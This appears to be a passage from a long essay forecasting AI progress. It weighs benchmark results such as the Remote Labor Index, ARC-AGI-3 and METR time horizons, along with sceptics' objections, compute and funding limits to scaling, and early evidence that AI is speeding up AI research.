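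Within ten years, machines have mastered four of the five items at least in part, the exception being manual dexterity. But people who doubt that human-level AI is near now have other abilities in mind, and most of those are harder to test.

### Whole paid projects

Exam questions and coding exercises are small and clearly defined, unlike most jobs. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses 240 projects that professionals had already completed, mostly freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork. The projects include video games, product designs, architectural drawings and data analysis. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, and a few took more than 100 hours.

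An AI agent receives the original brief and accompanying files. Three human evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned job. The automation rate is the share of projects on which a majority judges the agent's work at least as good as the freelancer's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried a checklist for each project, but a design can satisfy every item and still look amateurish. They keep 230 of the projects private so that developers can't train on them.

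When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. These were mostly cheap ones, worth only 1.2% of the total value. Many of the failures were crude. Across the agents, about 18% of submissions had corrupted files and 36% were incomplete. Failures included an eight-second video where the client had asked for eight minutes, and a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next.

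Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 4.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in the summer of 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Better models explain only part of this rise, because the Center for AI Safety had also improved the software that ran the summer's agents.

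A percentage can't keep doubling for long because it stops at 100, so the odds, the number of successes for each failure, are more informative. They rose from about 1 success per 39 failures to about 7 per 10, a factor of 27 in little more than a year, or one doubling about every two and a half months. At that pace, the best agent would match freelancers on 90% of the projects by autumn 2027.

Progress may well slow before then. The remaining projects are presumably more difficult, and as the agents' work improves, its faults become harder to spot. Evaluators spent about 11 minutes on each judgement in 2025, which was enough to notice a missing soundtrack but might not be enough to find a subtle mistake in an engineering drawing. The original freelancer scores 100% by definition, but a second freelancer with the same brief would sometimes do worse. An ordinary professional would therefore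 score below 100%, though it is hard to say how far below.

The index can also be used to check METR's time horizons. METR gives GPT-6 Astra a 50% time horizon of one working week, which implies that it should complete roughly three quarters of the tasks that take a person 11.5 hours. It completed about a fifth of the index's projects. Part of the difference is that the projects include a lot of visual design, while METR's tasks are mostly software, so neither number represents work in general.

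Mazeika and colleagues left out jobs that involve talking to the client, working in a team or waiting to see a result, so an AI could score 100% on the index and still be bad at working with other people.

### Games without instructions

François Chollet, an AI researcher, has argued since 2019 that people confuse skill with intelligence. A system can be very skilled because it has seen millions of similar problems. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns a new skill. According to The Decoder, he said in 2025 that the fashion for ever larger models had blurred this distinction. In his view, a bigger model stores more patterns, which doesn't help with a problem that matches none of them.

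François Chollet's ARC-AGI tests are puzzles that require almost no prior knowledge. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) reported that the best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of the second version. They argued that AI reasoning still depended on how much relevant knowledge a model had gained in training.

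The third version, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of turn-based games with no instructions and no stated rules or goals. The player has to try things, see what happens, guess what counts as winning, and carry that knowledge into harder levels. When ARC Prize (2026), the foundation behind the tests, launched it on 25 March 2026, people scored 100% and the best AI scored 0.26%.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 still scored below 0.5% that spring. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the staff went through 160 recordings of the two models' games and reasoning. A common failure was to see correctly what a single action did but to form a wrong idea of how the whole game worked. By autumn the picture had changed completely, as the dated scores in ARC Prize's *Results* show:

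| Date in 2026 | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

GPT-6 Astra kept notes on each game in a kind of algebraic shorthand it invented as it played, recording where objects were, how they interacted and what to do next. It also learned quickly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares it with about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles. On 96% of levels, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person who finished the level. ARC Prize had expected people to need fewer actions than machines even after machines could solve the games.

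Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, objects that the near-perfect score depended on the harness, the software that carries moves between the game and the model. Astra scored 62.7% under ARC Prize's standard harness, which discards the model's reasoning after each request except for any notes it writes. It scored 99.9% under OpenAI's own harness, which keeps that reasoning and condenses long histories. OpenAI had already found in July that these two changes tripled GPT-5.6's score (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

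The harness does account for 37 points, but it contains no knowledge of the games, and it lets a model keep its train of thought between moves, as human players do. Most of the same progress also appears under the standard harness. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 now leads under that harness with 81.2%. Eight months earlier, no model had reached 0.5%.

This is hard to reconcile with the strong form of Chollet's argument, that the methods behind today's models can't cope with anything truly new. A weaker form still holds. He said in 2025 that the field would have to move towards systems that adapt to a problem while working on it, and the best models now do so. Success on one version of the test also doesn't guarantee success on the next. In November, Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but only 2.55%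 on ARC-AGI-3.

ARC Prize doesn't regard Astra as a general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike much of life. Chollet has suggested that general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can think of tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. AI took about five years to score well on ARC-AGI-1, little more than one year on ARC-AGI-2, and less than six months on ARC-AGI-3. The foundation plans a fourth version for early 2027, which will test whether AI can come up with original ideas. Most people find that difficult too, so the choice suggests that tasks only people find easy are becoming hard to find, at least among those that can be done on a screen.

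Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the field, has argued for years that neural networks generalise unreliably because they lack symbols, meaning explicit rules and variables that apply to any case, familiar or not. On his view, more examples would make more cases familiar but would not supply the rules. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) feels vindicated that the model builds symbolic descriptions of its games. He adds that the key question is how robust this ability is, and he expects plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world.

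Some independent evidence supports the value of symbols. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built a program without a neural network that solved 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at negligible cost. The program and the previous year's winning neural system did better together than either did alone. But Marcus's vindication may also count against him, because Astra may have learned to use symbols through training, which he thought was impossible. OpenAI has published too little about how the system works for outsiders to tell whether it did.

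Marcus's prediction about open-ended work is easier to check. The best published score on the Remote Labor Index rose from about 16% in the summer to 41% in November. If it stalls around 60%, with agents still making mistakes that no professional would make, he will have been right about robustness. He will have been wrong if agents score 90% or more on a new set of projects.

### Learning on the job

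Language models don't learn on the job the way people do. A new accountant is a burden in the first week but valuable after six months, because by then she knows how the firm does things. A language model's weights stay fixed, so after six months it is the same model as on the first day, apart from whatever it can look up.

AI models still lack what researchers call continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience without losing what they already knew. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in June 2025 that this was the main reason companies weren't replacing more office workers with AI. An employer can't point out a mistake to a model once and trust that it will remember the correction, as a person would.

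Continuing to adjust the weights, the obvious remedy, can cause "catastrophic forgetting", a problem psychologists and computer scientists have known about since the 1980s. A network stores all its skills in the same weights, so changes that help with a new task can overwrite what it needed for old ones. One employer's corrections are also very few compared with the millions of examples used in ordinary training. More training before release doesn't solve the problem, because the training data doesn't contain facts such as which of the employer's suppliers always invoices late.

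Developers work around this by having models keep notes, and ARC-AGI-3 measures how well that works. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% when it keeps its own reasoning and 70.3% when it has to rely on notes, a loss of about 30 points in games that take a person around ten minutes each. The human testers had no notes. Over six months of work, the loss could be far greater. But GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with notes in September, so OpenAI's models are getting better at deciding what to write down.

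Other approaches change the weights during use. Around the end of 2024, Google researchers described a design called Titans, in which part of the network keeps learning as it reads. In the ARC Prize competitions, some entrants train their models further on each puzzle's few examples before answering. According to Faisal, one entry in the 2026 contest had 76 million weights, very few by current standards, and solved about 36% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles on the public leaderboard after training from scratch. That suggests learning a narrow skill doesn't always take a giant model and trillions of words.

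Models can also learn on the job more slowly, from one release to the next. A developer can train its next model on what its agents did across many customers' projects, where the customers allow it, though that model still won't know what a firm keeps private. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 at the start of September and Fable 5.2 in November. Employees don't learn through updates every ten weeks or so, but a human workforce can't pass an improvement to all its members at once, as a new model does to every copy.

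If an agent that had spent six months in a company clearly outperformed a fresh copy with access to all the same files, that would show the gap had closed. Patel seems not to expect the gap to remain a barrier for decades, and *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he now expects superintelligence by 2030.

### Long work and research judgement

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that language models should fail at long tasks because they produce their output one piece at a time, and each piece may contain an error. If 1% of pieces do, the chance of producing 100 without an error is 0.99^100, or 37%. For 500 pieces it is less than 1%. In his argument, more training lowers the error rate but never to zero, so a model will always fail if the task is long enough.

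The arithmetic is right, but it applies only if errors are never repaired. If the agent finds and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error, and the chance of completing 500 steps rises to about 61%. Where a program can check every step, as with computer-checked proofs, almost no errors remain, and AI has produced proofs that a single bad step would have ruined. These results are strong evidence against LeCun's claim that errors must accumulate.

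His argument still describes hard-to-check work well. Mazeika and colleagues traced many failures on the Remote Labor Index to agents that couldn't verify their own work, especially when that meant looking at a building from several sides or playing a game through. METR also measured a much shorter time horizon for 80% success than for 50%. People make errors at every step too, but a careful engineer finishes a long project because she notices most of hers in time and colleagues catch some of the others.

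Deciding which research is worth doing is even harder to check. According to Faisal, ARC Prize's organisers concluded from the year's results that AI can work exhaustively through open problems once they have been formalised. Somebody first has to decide that a problem matters and state it precisely. In METR's November tests, even the best model was only borderline at this kind of judgement.

Training has helped less here because reinforcement learning needs many attempts and a quick, trustworthy score. A choice of research direction may take a year to prove right or wrong, and that gives only one example. Records of past choices are also misleading, because researchers publish the projects that worked and say little about the ones they dropped.

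Human experts, however, are not very good at judging research. In 2014 the organisers of the machine learning conference NIPS sent 166 papers to two committees. The committees disagreed about a quarter of them, and one would have rejected more than half of the papers the other accepted. If experts agree this poorly about finished research, they probably agree even less about research that hasn't started. An AI could therefore match most of them without being very good. It would also be difficult to prove that it had, because the tests need expert judges and the experts disagree with each other.

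A convincing test would give equal budgets to research programmes chosen by AI and programmes chosen by leading scientists, with judges who don't know which are which. It would take a year or two to run.

### Hands, kitchens and Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to get computers to play draughts or pass intelligence tests at an adult level, but very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. The idea that tasks easy for people can be hard for machines, and vice versa, became known as Moravec's paradox.

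Moravec proposed an evolutionary reason why abstract thought is easier to engineer than perception and movement. Animals have been seeing, moving and grasping for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has refined these abilities so thoroughly that people use them without effort or awareness. Abstract thought is perhaps a hundred thousand years old. People find it hard because they are not yet good at it, so engineers have a lower level of skill to match.

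This explains a good deal, but it doesn't fit the order in which machines have gained abilities since 2012. Vision is one of the oldest human abilities, yet machines were classifying photographs about as accurately as people by 2015, ten years before they won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. The supply of data explains that order better. The internet holds billions of captioned photographs and trillions of words, but hardly any records of what a hand feels as it ties a shoelace. If so, dexterity is hard for today's machines mainly because people have recorded so little data about it, and companies can record more.

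Robots with general household skills are improving but are still a long way behind software agents. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, though it was slow and made mistakes. That year's BEHAVIOR challenge tested simulated robots on 50 household chores, and the winning entry earned about 26% of the available marks. People can do almost all such chores. The result is a year old, and Anthropic mentions "substantial progress on robotics evaluations" in its tests of the new Claude models.

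Many firms hope to teach humanoid robots by showing them videos of people at work. Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, objected in 2025 that video doesn't record touch, while a human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors. More video can't supply that missing information. In January 2026 he predicted that deployable robots will remain far less dexterous than human hands beyond 2036.

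The usual reply is that better vision can make up for some of a robot's missing sense of touch, and that firms can fit touch sensors and collect the data themselves. Every working robot adds data, and the others can copy what it learns. That sounds plausible, but the robots must first be useful enough to sell in large numbers. Brooks would be wrong if, before 2036, an ordinary family could buy a robot that cleaned an unfamiliar kitchen about as well and as fast as a hired cleaner, day after day, without a remote operator's help.

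LeCun's main objection to language models also concerns the physical world, which text describes in little detail. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes as the largest language models have read. He wants AI to learn a world model, an internal picture that lets it predict what will happen if it acts, and he doesn't believe that predicting words will produce a good one. Astra's notes on its games look very much like world models, which counts against his view. But those games have only a few objects and exact rules, while a kitchen has wet plates, loose lids and many other things that are harder to predict.

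LeCun doubts that language models are the right method more than he doubts that human-level AI can be reached. At Meta he backed V-JEPA 2, a system that learned from more than a million hours of video. It then needed only 62 hours of robot data to pick up and move objects with robot arms in unfamiliar laboratories. If he is right, developers have been using the wrong approach for physical tasks and could speed up by switching. If a robot controlled by a descendant of today's language models did well in unfamiliar kitchens, that would show he was wrong.

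### What a list of gaps can prove

In March 2026, people scored 100% on unfamiliar games and machines scored about zero. The best models closed that gap in less than six months. Greene inferred that the singularity was very far away from a list of things machines couldn't do, but a similar list made in March 2026 could have had unfamiliar games near the top.

A score near zero is weak evidence that AI is far from human level, because many tests give credit only for a finished result. An agent that understands most of a game may score no better than one that understands none of it. ARC Prize noticed an almost binary pattern in frontier models, which generally played about as efficiently as a person once they had grasped how a game worked. The harness also masked some of the models' ability.

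A short list of remaining problems doesn't show that they will be solved soon, either. In 2007 several driverless cars completed a 60-mile course through mock city streets in a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, and little seemed left to solve. But Waymo didn't open a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix until 2020, and six years later such services still cover a limited number of cities. If household robots are now where cars were in 2007, a similar thirteen-year delay would use up nearly all of the time Greene has left.

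AI has closed many gaps, but this is only modest evidence that it will close the rest, because the closed gaps are not a random sample. Most involved tasks that a computer can score instantly or that people have demonstrated millions of times on the internet, and either property makes it easier to train a model. Research judgement, months of experience in one firm and the sense of touch needed to handle a wet plate have neither property.

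The Remote Labor Index is the best evidence that progress extends beyond areas like mathematics. Human evaluators judge each project as a whole, the developers can't see most of the projects, and much of the work is visual, yet scores rose steeply. It is a single index, but it deserves more weight than another mathematics benchmark would.

The sceptics give reasons to expect delay, but their arguments give a child born in 2026 little reason to think that the gaps will outlast her. Williams, who counts himself a sceptic, says that the sceptics' best arguments concern the speed and scale of what is coming, not its direction. He also rejects the idea that human abilities depend on mysterious mechanisms that no machine could copy. Chollet and LeCun have each founded a company to build what they consider missing, which suggests that they don't expect it to take eighty years. Brooks's prediction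 about hands extends only a little past 2036. Greene has more reason to think that a gap will outlast her, because it would need to last only until about 2041.

### Which gaps hold up AI research

The research stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which doesn't need every human ability, because its work takes place almost entirely on computers.

| Gap | Does AI research need the ability? |
|---|---|
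| Judging which research is worth doing | Yes. Compute is limited, so someone has to choose the experiments. |
| Reliability over long work | Yes, though tests catch many errors in code. A wrong conclusion from a sound experiment is harder to catch. |
| Learning on the job | Partly. Experience of a project helps, but a developer can also train it into the next model. |
| Coping with unfamiliar problems | Yes. The best models now do this well in games with fixed rules. |
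| Visual design, video and dealing with clients | Hardly at all. |
| Work with the hands | No, except to build and repair the computers. |

AI research requires almost no dexterity, which is the clearest remaining gap. It also has little need for much of the work that agents fail at on the Remote Labor Index, such as floor plans and animation. Anyone who judges the length of the research stage from a general list of human abilities will therefore probably overestimate it.

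A single missing ability, such as research judgement, can hold up the whole stage. Until AI judgement improves, people can supply it and leave the rest of the work to agents, but the pace then depends on how much of the research has to wait for their decisions. A lack of good robots would matter later. It would delay human-level machine intelligence and could also slow the world stage, since somebody still has to build the factories and power stations.

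## What pays for the progress, and how long it can last

AI companies closed those gaps while increasing the resources behind their models several-fold each year. They can't keep that up indefinitely, because the world economy grows by only about 3% a year. Whether the recent pace is a useful guide to progress by 2040 depends on what produced it and on when money, chips or electricity run short.

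### Five inputs

The first input is training compute. The November 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Training costs rise about 3.5-fold a year, and a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 1.5 times as much performance as the year before, which multiplies out to roughly fivefold growth. The figure is less certain for the newest models because companies rarely publish how much compute they use.

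An algorithm that reaches the same capability with half the compute has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. Researchers therefore multiply compute by algorithmic efficiency to get "effective compute". If a developer uses five times the compute and algorithms that are three times as efficient, effective compute is fifteen times as large.

The rate of algorithmic progress is very uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates it at about 3× a year from the falling price of running models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of 6×, but its results range from 1× to 50× across model families. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10×, with an 80% range from 2× to 50×, and says that much of this may come from better training data rather than better algorithms.

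Researchers also need compute for experiments. Alex Paino, who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good in small runs and then disappoint in large ones, so testing them properly takes a lot of compute. I know of no public growth rate for experimental compute alone. The closest figure is for OpenAI's total compute, which grew about fourfold a year through 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

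The remaining inputs, people and data, grow more slowly. OpenAI's staff has been growing 1.6-fold a year, the figure used in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025). Training datasets have grown 2.7-fold a year, according to *AI in 2030*, an Epoch AI study commissioned by Google DeepMind.

### A scaling law for time horizons

A scaling law is a regular relationship between the resources that go into a model and how well the model performs. Whitfill and colleagues estimate one for time horizons:

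h = k × (A × C)^0.454

Here h is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is the algorithmic multiplier and k is a constant. Multiplying effective compute by 10 multiplies the time horizon by 10^0.454, or about 2.8, so a 40-hour horizon would grow to about 114 hours. Doubling the time horizon takes about 4.6 times the effective compute.

The exponent comes from two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models differ in size but use nearly the same methods, which isolates the effect of compute. The relationship held fairly well over a ten-thousandfold range of compute, though it levelled off somewhat at the top. The exponent of 0.454 is a rough figure because most of the time horizons were converted from benchmark scores.

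If this relationship holds, effective compute has to grow about 14-fold a year for time horizons to double every seven months. Training compute grows 5-fold a year, so better methods have to supply the remaining factor of just under 3, which is close to the lower estimates above. For time horizons to double every 3.6 months, effective compute would have to grow about 160-fold a year, and better methods would have to supply a factor of 32. That is within the range of the estimates but well above anyone's best guess. Perhaps methods are improving that fast, companies are using more compute than outsiders think, or reinforcement learning has changed the exponent relating compute to time horizons.

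### The same growth to 2030 and 2035

Exponential growth looks manageable for a few years and then quickly stops looking that way. The table projects current growth rates forward from the end of 2026. Its figure for Anthropic's spending comes from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and its figure for electric power comes from *AI in 2030*.

| Input | Growth per year | By the end of 2030 | By the end of 2035 |
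|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5× | 625× | 2 million× |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4× | 256× | 260,000× |
| Training data | 2.7× | 53× | 7,600× |
| Computing power of new AI chips | 2.5× | 39× | 3,800× |
| Electric power for the largest training run | 2.1× | 19× | 790× |
| OpenAI's staff | 1.6× | 6.6× | 69× |

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. If that spending quadrupled every year, it would reach $10 trillion a year by late 2030 and exceed the size of today's world economy two years later. The industry's total investment in chips and data centres is growing more slowly. It should reach about $1 trillion in 2027, and the biggest cloud companies have been raising their investment by about 70% a year. At that rate, the total would reach about $5 trillion in 2030, which is conceivable, and $70 trillion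 in 2035, which is more than half of what the world now produces in a year.

If the trend continues, the largest training run of 2030 would need about 10 gigawatts of electricity, which only the largest power plants can generate, though developers could spread the run over several sites. By 2035, the largest run would need about 400 gigawatts, close to the 477 gigawatts that the entire United States generated on average in 2023.

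**Chips and memory.** By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023. If that total grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach 2 billion H100 equivalents in 2030 and 190 billion in 2035, about twenty for every person on Earth. Newer chips are more powerful, so there would be fewer physical chips. Each chip also needs a lot of very fast memory, which now makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Three companies make nearly all of this memory, and a new memory factory takes years to build.

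**Data.** In 2025 Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *AI in 2030* estimates that people have written between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens of public text. If training data grows 2.7-fold a year, a training run would use up even the higher figure in 2028. Images, video and sound might increase the supply tenfold, enough for a little over two more years of growth. Developers can also have models produce their own training data. For its R1 model, DeepSeek turned tens of millions of tokens of problems with checkable answers into trillions of tokens of worked reasoning. Producing data this way takes a lot of compute, so a shortage of text would mostly lead to more demand for chips.

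Growth at these rates will end before 2035 unless AI transforms the economy that pays for it.

### Which limit comes first

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* concluded that power would be the first constraint, followed by chips. It judged that a training run of 2 × 10^29 calculations would probably be feasible by 2030. That is about 400 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest run it knows of. If training runs grow fivefold a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025, they would reach that size in the spring of 2029.

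The same study describes a later limit, the "latency wall". Each training step needs the result of the one before, so beyond some point adding chips no longer makes training faster. The study puts this limit between 3 × 10^30 and 10^32 calculations. Even with unlimited electricity and chips, training runs that grew fivefold a year from the 2030 estimate would reach the wall in two to four years, unless engineers found a different way to arrange the work.

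In 2026, ready-to-use computing capacity has been scarce. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes how Anthropic's paying customers ran into usage limits and outages because the company couldn't add servers fast enough. In June, *The Epoch Brief* reported an estimate by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla that the world's capacity to supply tokens was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand appeared to be growing about tenfold. The writer Benjamin Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the price of renting AI chips, which used to fall by about 30% a year, had risen by 30% in four months. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so more spending can't relieve the shortage quickly.

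Money has been surprisingly easy to raise. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt that investors provided for Anthropic's chips and data centres, under a programme announced when the company's annual revenue was below $9 billion. Broadcom, which profits from the chips, guaranteed most of the $34.5 billion lent for them. Lenders charged 5.75% on the largest guaranteed portion and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that had no guarantee. The 8.5% rate is expensive, but lenders would have wanted far more if they had thought Anthropic was likely to fail.

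The Information reports the opposite view, that capital has become the main bottleneck. A gigawatt of capacity can cost up to $50 billion, and meeting one projection of demand for 2030 would require almost $7 trillion of investment. In June, five of the largest technology companies were on course to spend more on equipment by the autumn than their businesses brought in. Both views can be right about different years, because investors can finance tens of billions of dollars on the promise of future revenue, but trillions would require actual revenue.

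That revenue is growing very fast. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. Growth may already be slowing, since their revenue nearly doubled in the first three months and the next doubling took about four.

The leading companies can also increase their compute faster than the chip industry grows by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 20% of the world's AI compute in the spring of 2026. If their compute grows fourfold a year and the world's grows 2.5-fold, they'll have all of it in about three and a half years, towards the end of 2029. In practice they would slow down earlier, since Google and others won't give up their chips. Once their share stopped rising, continued fourfold growth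 would need world spending on AI infrastructure to more than double every year. Doubling alone would take it from $1 trillion in 2027 to $8 trillion in 2030 and past the size of today's world economy in 2034.

Developers have also been making their training runs about 1.4 times as long each year. Epoch AI expects this to stop around 2027, because a run longer than about nine months would be out of date before it finished. Once runs stop getting longer, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless companies add chips even faster.

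Most likely, data centres and chips are the main limit on AI progress now, and money will be from around the end of the decade. A collapse in investor confidence could make money the main limit at any time before then.

### If compute grows no faster than the economy

Whitfill and colleagues modeled how slower compute growth would affect time horizons. They assume that only experimental compute limits the discovery of better algorithms. Algorithmic progress then slows along with compute growth, so if compute takes twice as long to double, the time horizon does too. Using OpenAI's 2025 forecast of its spending, they projected a one-month time horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the delay was seven years.

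In a harsher case, compute grows fourfold a year until the end of 2029, while time horizons double every seven months, the older and slower rate. From 2030, spending grows only as fast as the world economy, at 3% a year, while the compute each dollar buys keeps rising by 30% a year, roughly its long-run average. Compute then grows about 34% a year (1.03 × 1.3 ≈ 1.34). It doubles every 2.4 years instead of every six months, and the time horizon doubles every 2.8 years instead of every seven months. If chips also stopped improving, compute would double only every 23 years and the time horizon every 27.

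The table shows how many years from now the time horizon would reach 2,000 hours, about a working year, from each of the four starting points used earlier.

| Starting point in late 2026 | No slowdown | Spending slows, chips keep improving | Spending slows, chips stop improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (METR's tasks, 50% success) | 3 | 4 | 17 |
| 8 hours (METR's tasks, 80%) | 5 | 11 | 80 |
| 2 hours (OpenAI's own work, 50%) | 6 | 16 | 135 |
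| 16 minutes (OpenAI's own work, 80%) | 7.5 | 24 | 214 |

Without a slowdown, the choice of starting point shifts the date by about four years, but with one, it can determine whether a person lives to see that date. If chips keep improving, the two lower starting points give dates beyond the 15 years Greene can expect to live, but a 40-year-old would still see all four dates. If chips stop improving too, Greene would see none of them, and even a newborn could count on seeing only the first.

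If the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months continued instead, three of the four would reach 2,000 hours by the end of 2029, before the slowdown could affect them. The fourth would take 7 years with improving chips and 43 without. Each year of fast growth before the slowdown therefore makes a large difference to the timing.

The last column probably underestimates how much hardware can improve. *AI in 2030* cites an analysis that leaves room for at least a fiftyfold improvement in chips, which would take about 15 years at 30% a year. But the 24 years in the middle column include 21 years of such improvement, so that figure may be too high.

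### Why the chance of arrival may peak this decade

80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* argues that investment in compute and research can't keep growing at current rates much beyond 2030, so either AI becomes able to sustain its own progress by about then, or progress slows. Human-level AI should therefore be more likely to arrive in the years before a slowdown than in the same number of years after it.

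Suppose nobody knows how much compute it takes to produce a superhuman AI researcher, and each tenfold increase has a 15% chance of being enough if the earlier ones weren't. If compute grows fivefold a year, each year covers 70% of a tenfold step on a logarithmic scale, which gives an annual chance of about 11%. At 1.34-fold growth, a year covers only 13% of a step and the annual chance falls to 2%. The three fast years to the end of 2029 would then have a 29% chance of producing such a researcher. If they didn't, the twelve slow years from 2030 to 2041 would have only a 22% chance.

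The 15% is invented for the example, but the roughly fivefold drop in the annual chance doesn't depend much on it. Most of Greene's chance therefore comes early. If there is still no superhuman AI researcher in 2032 and compute growth has slowed, she should become considerably more doubtful, even though she may have nine years left.

A newborn's long life would allow for less AI progress than one might expect if spending on compute grew only as fast as the economy after 2030. At 3% a year, spending would grow about tenfold by 2106. With chips fifty times better, that would provide about 500 times more compute. At today's rate, developers increase their compute that much in less than four years.

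### Whether algorithms or AI labour could take over

All of this assumes that the obstacle is a lack of compute. If the obstacle is a missing idea, such as a way for models to keep learning on the job, a small team might find it in any year, and there would be no reason for the chance of finding it to drop sharply in 2030. Even if compute grew more slowly, the world would still have far more chips than it has now, and thousands of researchers looking for better ways to use them.

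Recent history also counts against the strict model of Whitfill and colleagues. If time horizons grew in step with compute, compute should have started doubling about twice as fast when the doubling time of time horizons fell from seven months to less than four. Public estimates of compute show no such change. In one variant of the model, which allowed for the levelling off in their data, a slowdown in compute growth delayed a one-week time horizon by seven years. Roughly a year after their paper was published, METR put GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at about a working week.

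The opposing argument is that many algorithmic gains depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared older language models with modern ones at different amounts of compute. For small models, a decade of better methods may have cut the compute needed by a factor of only about 20, less than the gain from better hardware. For large models, the factor was in the thousands, and most of the gain came from switching to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. This suggests that some of the apparently steady progress from new ideas comes from one old idea that helps more as compute grows, and that this progress would stop when compute stopped growing. However, the experiments used small models, and the figures for large ones are extrapolated across a hundred-thousandfold gap. The experiments also did not measure the effect of better training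 data, which may depend less on scale.

AI labour is the other candidate. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million copies of a leading model at once, while frontier companies employ thousands of people. In the year to autumn 2026, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. A slowdown in chip production would therefore not cause an equal slowdown in the supply of AI researchers, though they would still compete for the compute their experiments need.

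Finally, AI could raise the ceiling by making the economy grow faster than 3% a year. You and Bye calculate that if the revenue of the leading AI companies kept tripling every year, it would match the present world economy in about six years, though they don't offer this as a forecast. So by the early 2030s, either that growth will have slowed sharply or AI will have changed the economy so much that 3% is the wrong growth rate to assume.

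## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

AI labour can make up for slower growth in compute only if it speeds up research. Until autumn 2026, nearly all the evidence that it does came from the AI companies. METR then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying data that outsiders never see, and published its assessment on 5 November 2026.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews with staff and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Some of the scores were for unreleased models. METR didn't ask to try those models and used only records and interviews. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the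 Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR relies on donations and accepts no payment from AI companies, though these companies give it free access to their models.

METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

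The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval doesn't account for uncertainty about how to analyse the data, and other reasonable methods give estimates from 1.1, which would be almost no acceleration, to 2.9.

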